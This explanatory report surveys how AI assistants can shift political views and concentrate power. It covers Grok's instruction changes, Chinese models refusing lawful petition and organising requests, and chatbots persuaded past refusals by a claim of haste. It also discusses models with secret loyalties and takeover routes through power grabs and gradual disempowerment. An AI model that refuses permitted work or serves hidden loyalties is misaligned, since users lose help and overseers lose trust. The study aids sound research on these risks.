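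Changing a model's politics after its first stage of training takes little text. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most came out left of centre. Five models not yet trained for conversation showed no such lean, but their answers were too incoherent to establish where the lean comes from. Rozado then moved a model to chosen points on the political spectrum by training it further on modest amounts of selected text.

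The clearest evidence on hidden instructions concerns xAI's chatbot Grok. Fortune (2025) reports that users noticed Grok's answers shift to the right in July 2025, after xAI changed its instructions. One answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental". According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters then asked Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive sets of instructions. This is a better test than comparing old answers with new ones, because the reporters could see what the instructions themselves changed.

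An owner can change an assistant's politics within hours, but not always in the intended direction. By 11 July, the updates to Grok had moved more than half of its answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, presumably did not want this leftward shift, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues.

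An owner's views can also affect answers without anyone ordering it. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although its published instructions did not tell it to. The most likely explanation, which The Decoder credits to the programmer Simon Willison, is that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. xAI later said it had stopped the searches.

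### The sources an assistant looks up

Many assistants search the web while preparing an answer, so whoever controls which sources they use can influence the answer. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore any source that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change after users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025).

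Outsiders can influence the search as well. Li and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes using articles from one country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. American campaigns have started writing material for chatbots to repeat, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's reporting. Publishing such material is the cheapest way for a campaign or government without its own assistant to influence what assistants tell people.

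### Legal orders in China

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they forbid content that undermines national unity or encourages people to overturn the socialist system. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public, and the internet regulator checks how their models answer sensitive questions.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese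 scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Two results suggest that companies restrict their models to comply with the rules, although a comparison of existing models can't prove it. Training text alone could also produce such differences, since Chinese websites have been censored for decades, but it should mainly affect answers in Chinese. Pan and Xu found that switching language mattered much less than switching to a model from another country. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on less sensitive topics.

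In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test on ten models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused the English versions.

| Models developed in | Request about China (% refused) | About a foreign democracy (% refused) | About an invented place (% refused) |
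|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| United States | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in China.

The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests to help organise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise even in support of the government. This fits La Boétie's observation that discontented people are harmless to a ruler as long as they don't know one another. American models showed a weaker version of both patterns, and the study does not establish why.

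A user who is refused an answer knows to look elsewhere, but newer models may refuse less often. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, showed politically sensitive pictures to models that can describe images, and also asked about some of the subjects in words. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that promoted the official account rose from 4.8 to 33 per cent, while refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 per cent. Some models described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade. The four Qwen models differ in size and design, so these results do not show that Alibaba set out to replace refusals with propaganda. But an auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship was declining.

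### Error, intent and neutrality

Some political faults in assistants are plainly accidental. In October 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported a Washington Post test of six chatbots with addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 voter guides, 48 per cent did not name the address's congressional district, and 22 per cent of the rest named the wrong one, so about four in ten named the right one. ChatGPT repeated a mistake about a Georgia county from a largely AI-generated site whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop". It also listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

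Another study that month, *Bot Mutiny*, tested seven chatbots and search tools on practical questions about voting. It reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers were outdated or wrong, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time. Anthropic replied that the researchers' way of connecting to the model might have left some safeguards inactive, but the researchers said a separate check through the website gave comparable results. States United's *AI and Elections* also found incomplete and inconsistent answers from ChatGPT and Google, although accuracy was improving.

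These results show that companies have imperfect control over what their assistants say about elections, even when they are trying to be careful. None of the results shows that the errors favoured a party. In NPR's own test, five chatbots all declined at first to recommend candidates. After a few more prompts, such as a claim to be in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for a fictional liberal voter and a fictional conservative one.

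Other disputes have no agreed right answer. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that the descriptions varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. Even American models differed on progressive values. On Crimea, Russian media stress who controls the territory, while Ukrainian media stress whose it is under international law. Whether an assistant reports one of these facts or both, someone will call it biased.

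Refusing to help isn't neutral either. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, points out that a system may write a policy discussion but refuse a short persuasive post on the same subject, which affects what its users can publish. Agreeing with everybody doesn't help, because models that adapt to each user's views create personalised echo chambers, according to *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics.

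Liu and colleagues' method avoids some of this difficulty. People who disagree about how much help an assistant should give with petitions can still agree that it should treat the same petition the same way in two cities. But the method can't detect a slant that affects every version of a question equally.

### Three ways to weaken judgement

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion and manipulation. In the eight-week stealth experiment, a hidden slant worked better on a topic that people were already discussing. *DeepSeek for healthcare* also cites research in which partisan models changed people's policy views and political decisions.

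The second mechanism is cognitive offloading, in which people hand over thinking they would otherwise do themselves. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies the idea to beliefs. A person offloads a belief by accepting a claim mainly because an assistant endorsed it. Reading and weighing the assistant's reasons doesn't count as offloading, because the person is still taking part in forming the belief.

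People seem to accept AI-written political text without much scrutiny. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults gave an AI their views on political proposals, as a rating, notes or a paragraph of their own. The AI wrote a paragraph for them, and the researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, usually very slightly. This doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed, and many of the paragraphs may have already reflected their views. But people who don't notice a slant in the model's writing could pass it on to other readers under their own names.

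There is less evidence of lasting harm to people's thinking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a link between frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking, but this link could also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Neither result concerns politics.

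The third mechanism is a feedback loop. AI-written text goes online, where other models are trained on it or retrieve it, and the range of ideas in circulation may shrink. In a small example, ChatGPT repeated an error from the Georgia voter site, and another site could then have copied it from ChatGPT.

*AI Epistemic Risks* argues that the three mechanisms probably strengthen one another. People who have stopped checking answers are easier to persuade, and their AI-written posts add to the text used to train later models. This is plausible, but researchers have mostly studied each mechanism separately, so no one knows how large any combined effect is. The paper also says that AI could greatly improve public reasoning if developers and institutions worked at it.

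### Assistants that act

Assistants are starting to carry out tasks for their users, such as sorting email or booking a room, as well as answer questions. Assistants that do this are called personal agents. Examples include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in 2026.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that solves problems before people have put them into words could weaken their curiosity and keep them from unfamiliar views. An agent could also affect political participation by what it leaves out. A user can read and object to its answer about a tax plan, but may never learn that its summary of the morning's email omitted an invitation to a public meeting. People who rely on an agent to book rooms and write to members would also find it harder to organise a protest if the agent refused to help. There is no public evidence that OpenAI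 or Meta has used its agents in these ways.

### Advising officials

Influencing an election means reaching thousands of voters, but a committee split five to four reverses its decision if one member of the majority switches sides. An assistant that officials consult could therefore matter politically even if its average effect on the public were close to zero.

*DeepSeek for healthcare* gives an example of the advice officials might receive. Asked about lead poisoning in the Chinese province of Shaanxi, DeepSeek supported suppressing parents' protests and restricting press coverage to prevent "unnecessary social panic". The paper also cites a simulated pandemic in which more than 70 per cent of the models tested recommended unconditional limits on people's movement based on factors such as vaccination status. Neither example shows that an official followed the advice. Officials usually have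 lawyers, colleagues and opponents who can object, but that protection weakens if all of them consult the same assistant.

This could also hurt a ruler. Autocrats often tolerate some criticism because it tells them which policies are failing and which local officials are corrupt. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers lose this information when models refuse harmless criticism along with calls to organise. A minister who asked such a model why a province was restless might get the same official account as everyone else.

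### What limits an owner's influence

Assistants can leave people better informed. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which researchers invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35, none of them affiliated with a party, to discuss their priorities with a voting-advice chatbot. The researchers found large gains in knowledge. Costello and colleagues' experiments, in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, also suggest this.

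Research since the 1950s also gives reason to doubt that any information source has great direct power. In *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, Badouard (2026) notes that sociologists have found that media influence is limited and mostly indirect. People take their views largely from those around them, including a few who follow the news closely and discuss it with the rest. This protects users who still talk about politics with other people, though a slanted assistant could influence a group through the one member who uses it.

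Users who are dissatisfied with one assistant can switch to a rival, and journalists can ask several assistants the same question and compare the answers. But assistants trained on the same web pages may share the same slant, and governments can limit users' choice, as China has done by blocking ChatGPT since 2023.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a different protection. The developer can't change a copy that someone else is running, and Rozado's results suggest that a group with modest resources could retrain one to remove a slant. But every copy comes with any restrictions the developer trained into the model, and most people will use it unchanged.

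Users who check answers have forced at least one correction, when they found an instruction that protected Musk and Trump from critical sources. They could read and quote that instruction. No single instruction states a slant that comes from millions of training documents, so detecting it takes a systematic comparison like the one Waight and colleagues made between languages.

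## Could influence over people lead to concentrated power without a coup?

Influence over people alone would probably not be enough to give a small group lasting control of a country. A group that also had great wealth, public office and AI that can do most people's jobs might gain such control without a coup. The weakest parts of this argument are the claims that everyone else would fail to organise against the group and that no rival would have comparable AI.

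The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them.
2. AI will let a small group win that cooperation more easily, or do without it.
3. The people who would object will not notice in time, or will be unable to organise.
4. No rival will have AI good enough to stop the group.
5. Once the group controls the important decisions, it will be able to keep control.

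### Three routes to concentrated power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes three routes to concentrated power in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company might sell the government models with secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

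Another route is for a company or country to become so rich from AI that governments depend on it or can no longer restrain it. The remaining route is epistemic interference, which is anything, deliberate or not, that erodes people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate in their own interest. Examples include secrecy, biased assistants, persuasion campaigns and technical change too fast for people to follow.

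Hadshar thinks epistemic interference on its own "probably won't" produce extreme concentration. The evidence on persuasion supports this, since eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed chatbot users' views. Persuading the public, however thoroughly, also doesn't give anyone control of the army. But interference could make the other routes easier. Legislators who don't understand what a company is doing will be slow to tax or regulate it, and the company can then spend its profits on more influence. An official who has seized an agency can control what it tells the public.

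The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power, which help to show how influence turns into other kinds of control. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and trade, military power from organised force, and political power from running the state. Suppose a company owns the AI assistant that most people consult. It starts with ideological power and gains economic power from subscriptions and advertising. It gains some political power when ministers rely on its advice and parties want favourable coverage from it. If the government then buys its systems for the police and the army, the company may also gain military power.

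Each of these steps can fail. Customers can leave, voters can elect a hostile government, and generals can refuse to buy weapons from a company they distrust. Mann's sources of power are partly independent, which is why the world's richest people cannot simply dictate laws today. The danger is greatest where one organisation already holds several of these sources, such as a government that controls its country's AI assistants as well as the police and army.

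### How much cooperation does a ruler need?

La Boétie and Arendt thought that every ruler depends on other people's obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) identifies three things modern states get from their citizens: tax revenue, staff for the security forces, and people to write, interpret and enforce the law. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can use their discretion.

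Some rulers have needed very few active supporters. A few battalions have occasionally been enough for a coup, and governments with large oil revenues can largely ignore taxpayers. But, as Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, small coups succeed when the rest of the army believes the plotters have already won and doesn't intervene. Oil states still need soldiers, engineers and labourers. So a ruler may need active help from only a small minority, but needs many other people not to interfere.

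AI could reduce both numbers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to 80,000 Hours. Anyone leading an undertaking of that size has to convince a large workforce that it is at least acceptable, which a leader with an AI workforce would not have to do. The political scientist Steven Feldstein argues that AI already helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the same concern: "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".

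Armies usually adopt technology slowly, and their existing suppliers resist being replaced. Hadshar argues that competition between countries can suddenly speed up adoption, and that a military with little experience of vetting AI would then vet it badly. A plotter also wouldn't need to automate the whole army if a small automated force could convince everyone else that resistance was hopeless. This is plausible for a power grab, but a group that wants to rule quietly for decades also has to get taxes collected and courts staffed, which takes far more automation than occupying a capital.

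### When institutions stop needing people

The public could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions depend on people to function. Most of us underestimate the second reason because we have never seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

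In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies pay people for their work and compete to sell them things. If AI did most of the work, the money now paid to workers would by default go to the owners of AI. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind militarily. Companies that profited from these changes could lobby governments not to reverse them.

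People might lose power without feeling any poorer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, incomes rise while people's share of wealth and influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Neither outcome necessarily puts a few people in charge, since control could pass to AI systems that no human directs. But during the transition, the people who own or command AI systems would gain the power that everyone else was losing.

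Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest comparison. Many are undemocratic, perhaps because their governments don't depend on citizens' taxes. Norway has a lot of oil and is a secure democracy. This may be because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other established democracies, or because it depends less on oil. Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If the degree of dependence is what matters, a country that got almost all its revenue from AI would be in more danger than any of them. Norway's example alone can't show which explanation is right.

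Retired and unemployed people keep their votes in today's democracies, although governments do not need their labour. This shows that people have rights for moral as well as economic reasons. However, these groups vote alongside tens of millions of workers who could go on strike, so we can infer little from their position about a country where nobody could strike.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while people still did a third of the work, those people would keep considerable bargaining power.

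### Influence may matter most during the transition

The two ideas in the argument's second premise are in tension, because a ruler has less need to persuade workers, officials and soldiers if AI can replace them.

Suppose a president needs 600,000 of the state's million employees to carry out an illegal order, but only 500,000 would do it. He could persuade another 100,000, or he could give AI the jobs of 100,000 who would refuse. Once AI held 600,000 of the jobs, he would not need any human employee to obey him.

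But the president may need people's agreement to get that far. Legislators have to fund the automated systems, judges have to allow them, and engineers have to build them. Voters could still elect someone who would cancel the programme. Influence is therefore most useful to a would-be ruler before automation is complete, and it may have to work on only a few hundred people. A lobbyist with AI could study each legislator closely and offer help with re-election as well as arguments.

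The public may also be unusually powerful for part of this period. Hadshar suggests that AI could take over office work before manual work, which would make manual workers more valuable for a while. They could use that time to demand lasting protections, but only if they saw the need. Hadshar imagines a society where elections continue but decide little, because unemployed voters choose whichever candidate promises the largest payments while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment.

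In that scenario, most of the influence is inducement rather than manipulation. People would accept the payments knowingly and might be better off than ever. This resembles Tocqueville's mild despotism, except that his citizens could in principle have taken back control of their affairs, which would be much harder for people with no labour to withhold.

### Why wouldn't everyone else stop it?

Hardly anyone wants a handful of people to run the world. The public would be worse off, and so would most billionaires, generals and politicians, as well as every AI company except the winner. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought this was the best reason to doubt the whole argument.

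Hadshar replies mainly that events might move too fast for institutions that work at human speed, or that people might not understand what was happening, especially if the powerful had much better AI for analysing it and were deliberately hiding what they were doing. Hadshar adds that some companies and governments are already racing for dominance in AI, although it is hard to see how most of them could expect to win.

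The reply about speed is strong if AI development accelerates suddenly, but weak if the change takes decades. The reply about confusion needs more support, because resistance can work without most people being well informed, as long as some well-placed people are. Hadshar therefore worries more about journalists and judges relying on the same biased assistants. Interfering with people's efforts to organise may also be easier than changing their minds, as the Chinese models' refusals to help organisers suggest.

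Hungary gives some evidence of the limits of controlling information. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed for 16 years and dominated much of the country's media, which gave the opposition leader Péter Magyar no airtime, according to an article in the Journal of Democracy. Magyar relied on social media and meeting people in person. In April 2026, his party, Tisza, won 53 per cent of the vote on a record turnout of about 80 per cent, as PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports. That gave it nearly 70 per cent of the seats, and Orbán conceded.

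The Conversation's *Viktor Orbán’s election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) notes that 43 per cent of Fidesz's own voters did not believe one of the campaign's claims. It attributes the defeat to a faltering economy and a united, credible opposition, which fits Guriev and Treisman's theory. But Hungarians could still hold rallies and hear the opposition online, and the government accepted the result. The election is good evidence that media dominance alone does not make a ruler safe, but weaker evidence about a ruler who also controls the AI assistants people use and does not need human officials.

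Leaders have been gaining power without abolishing elections. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that 41 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9 per cent in 2005. Its measure of the US Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century, while the electoral parts of its index stayed stable. These scores rest largely on experts' judgements and don't show that AI caused the decline, but they show that power can become much more concentrated in an established democracy while people continue to vote.

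The pace is less alarming than it looks from the figures. According to Re: Russia, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg observes that the current wave of democratic decline is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually brings less violence and less complete control. Slow erosion gives opponents time to win an election, as Magyar did.

Democracies cannot count on their institutions to keep government AI accountable. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found weaknesses in democracies as well as autocracies, including gaps in regulation and staff who failed to carry out required human checks. The researchers had expected large differences between types of government. They chose these systems partly because enough information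 about them was public, so the study can't show how common the weaknesses are.

### Would rivals have comparable AI?

A small group could not easily dominate people who had AI as good as its own. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best commercial ones, and several companies are competing to build the most capable models. This is currently one of the best reasons to expect power to stay distributed.

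The faster AI improves, the less protection a rival only a few months behind the leader gives against concentrated power. Suppose AI's capability, on some measure, doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If AI began to do most AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would leave the rival with less than 2 per cent. Many people who worry about extreme concentration expect such an acceleration, which they call an intelligence explosion. Others expect it to stall, perhaps because experiments need computing power that nobody can build quickly.

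The gap in released models also doesn't show the full difference in access to AI. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and people who download a model still need computers to run it. A citizens' group with the same model as its government but a thousandth of the chips can run only a thousandth as many copies. Hadshar expects the rich to be far better than everyone else at turning money into AI labour, because they have more chips and more data.

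Controlling the world would require that no rival has comparable AI, but controlling one country would not. A government could be years behind its foreign competitors and still be far ahead of its own citizens, and it could ban the models that citizens would use against it. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that people again get their information from a few central sources, as they did in the age of broadcast television, which makes censorship easier. Jennifer Pan, who studied Chinese models' refusals with Xu, said in the same interview that this concentration worries her more than AI's persuasiveness.

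### The dictator's dilemma

Rule by AI could be unusually durable for several reasons. 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little in a country with automated factories and an automated army. A single world government would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

Rulers have traditionally had another weakness: frightened people do not tell them the truth. In late 1989, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his party had assembled in Bucharest. Earlier crowds there had cheered him, but this one jeered, and film shows his shock. He and his wife were dead within four days. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, so Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator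 has more reason to be afraid.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, accept that fear hides discontent but dispute the conclusion. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives public support, while an unpopular one receives it only if frightened people pretend to support him, which happens more often in a more repressive country. The opposition can remove the ruler only if he is unpopular and has not called out his security forces. Calling them out is a burden for any ruler, but a smaller one for a more repressive ruler, who already has them in place.

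Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition will challenge him unless it thinks that chance is at least 60 per cent. The table shows what happens at three levels of repression.

| Chance that people feign support for an unpopular ruler (%) | Times the ruler is cheered, in 100 cases | Share of those times he is really popular (%) | Opposition's response if he does not call out his forces |
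|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 68 | Holds back |
| 50 | 65 | 46 | Challenges him |
| 90 | 93 | 32 | Challenges him |

In the mildest case, both sides can believe the cheering, so the ruler is safe without using force. In the harshest, nobody believes it, but calling out the security forces has so little downside for the ruler that he does it every time and survives. The dilemma is most dangerous between these extremes. If calling out his forces would take away more than 54 per cent of what power is worth to him, he does better to gamble that the cheering is real, and he then loses power 54 per cent of the time.

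A partly rigged election can help the ruler. In the middle case, he is cheered 65 times but is unpopular in 35 of those cases. He arranges to win the election whenever he is popular and in 20 of the 35 cases when he is not. He then wins 50 elections, 30 of them deservedly, and that 60 per cent is just enough for the opposition to accept the result. He now survives 77 per cent of the time instead of 46 per cent, without calling out his forces.

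The dilemma therefore depends on what the opposition believes as well as what the ruler knows. The published version of *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) emphasises that manipulating information in this way can lead to more repression, because the ruler can frighten people without losing all credible signs of support. Gitmez and Sonin find a related effect in their model, where harsher punishment of opponents makes propaganda more persuasive. If these models are right, a ruler who became better at influencing people would not necessarily use less force.

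### Can AI tell a ruler what people think?

A ruler who privately knew how popular he was could call out his forces only when he needed them, and the dilemma would disappear. AI might give him that knowledge by reading messages, watching crowds and talking to people.

The political scientist Eddie Yang doubts that influence over people could lead to concentrated power without a coup. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which repression teaches people to censor themselves, so a government's AI has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. The AI censored less accurately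 where there had been more censorship and repression. Roberts told Truex that the problem could be worst in a crisis, when people suddenly start saying things the model has never seen.

Governments can train censorship AI on examples from foreign websites, but people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on X or Facebook. Law (2026) says in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that Chinese platforms therefore still need human censors for doubtful cases. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and has reasons to want this to be true, but protesters did surprise the authorities in 2022 by holding up blank sheets of paper.

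Finding dissidents is harder still, because there are so few of them. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a 99 per cent accurate system scanning a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches about ten of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people. If the police act on every alert, they make thousands of new enemies, but if they make the system less sensitive, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can remove this trade-off.

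A government could reduce these false alarms by testing people more than once. A second check that was also 99 per cent accurate, and whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. AI could make second checks cheap, for example by reading everything a flagged person had written. But independent checks are hard to find, because someone who hides their opinions online probably also hides them on the telephone.

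People may be less careful about what they say to an AI assistant or companion, at least until the first arrests based on such conversations. A ruler might do better to keep the information secret and use it to fix what made people angry. In that case, AI would make the regime more stable partly by helping it govern better.

Surveillance has already helped some governments. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that unrest in a Chinese region led its police to buy more facial recognition AI, and they conclude that such technology entrenches the regime (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*). This does not contradict Yang, because recognising a known face is much easier than working out who is privately discontented.

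Even with surveillance, rulers still rely on armed men. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but millions of people still protested in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A government with enough automated weapons would not need anyone to agree to fire, so it could remain badly informed about its people for decades without much danger to itself.

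### Reasons to expect power to stay distributed

All five premises have to hold for long enough, and there are reasonable arguments that they won't. AI may prove less capable than its developers hope at tasks that decide who holds power, such as persuasion or research. Competition may keep good models cheap and widely available. Voters, journalists, courts and rich people who fear losing their position all have reasons to resist, and governments may tax the gains from AI and share them out. AI could also help citizens check official claims or combine their views in new forms of direct democracy.

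According to 80,000 Hours, one obstacle is that people who want power may be afraid to rely on AI to get it, because AI that doesn't reliably follow instructions could turn on them. This fear would protect everyone else only while AI remained unreliable. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its operators wanted, they would also remove a restraint on people seeking power.

Most of these reasons are good individually. But several depend on people acting in time, and none has been tested in an economy where AI does most of the work, so reasonable opinions vary widely. Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted even disagreed about which of the three routes matters most.

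### Could some concentration make the world safer?

Some people think that concentrating control of AI would reduce other dangers. A developer with no competitors could take its time over safety, whereas rivals may rush it. If one country had overwhelming power, great powers could not go to war with each other. And if only one organisation had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it.

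80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce these dangers too. It also distinguishes a world where one group is already in control from the struggle to gain that control. During the struggle, companies and countries that expected the winner to take everything would have more reason to race, hide their work and attack first. 80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect on other risks is unclear.

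The case for concentrating control of AI is strongest for a few capabilities. It makes sense to restrict who can use a model that could design a pandemic pathogen, just as governments restrict who can hold plutonium. But this does not justify letting the organisation that controls the model decide what citizens read, how the police behave or who may stand for election, or exempting that organisation from courts and inspectors.

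## What rules and safeguards limit manipulation by AI?

The European Union forbids manipulation by AI only where it is likely to cause significant harm, and changing how someone votes may not count as harm. China's rules against emotional manipulation also forbid content that challenges the state. The best-known American state laws on companion chatbots mostly require disclosure. AI companies also set their own limits, which they can change. There is little evidence that most of these measures make people harder to manipulate.

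### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans manipulation that meets four conditions, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Someone must put an AI system on the market or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

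A second ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, so a lonely user of an AI companion would usually have to rely on the first ban.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional. The Commission says it need not be. A chatbot that picked up manipulative habits from its training text or from users' feedback can break the law even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against serious harm. This is close to Klenk's view of manipulation as negligence.

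The harm threshold excludes much more. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention wider harm to society mainly as something that can add to these. Being misled into voting for another party does not obviously fit any of the four, and neither does the pressure De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, which delayed people's goodbyes by seconds. Under the guidelines, the ban could cover a companion that creates addiction-like dependence and a risk of suicide, but it would not cover one whose human manner only makes it more engaging.

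The companion described earlier, whose operator has secretly told it to keep users away from protests, deceives people and may well change what they do. But a regulator would have to show that missing a protest significantly harmed someone, and the guidelines say that Article 5 should be read narrowly because the fines are high. The regulator could reply that the Act also aims to protect democracy. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

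### Scores and the state's own exemptions

Article 5's ban on social scoring does not require significant harm. It applies when an AI system scores people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. It covers both governments and companies.

This rule would probably prohibit half-price rail travel that depended on a political loyalty score. The guidelines define unfavourable treatment as being treated less well than other people, so a court wouldn't need to decide whether the discount was an offer or a threat. But the ban covers only AI, so it wouldn't apply to a village official who added up the points on a calculator.

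Scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose, such as a credit check, remains lawful if it complies with laws that define which data are relevant and keep the consequences proportionate. A government with a parliamentary majority could try to pass such a law for its own scheme, but judges could still find the treatment disproportionate.

The exemption for national security is a larger gap. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. The Court of Justice has said that national security includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political structures. A government that saw its opponents as such a danger could claim the exemption for a covert persuasion campaign. It might lose in court, because the same court has ruled that a state can't escape EU law just by invoking national security,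 but someone would first have to discover the campaign and bring a case.

Each member state also decides whether and to what extent regulators can fine its public bodies. The Act therefore protects people more from a manipulative company than from their own government.

### Enforcement so far

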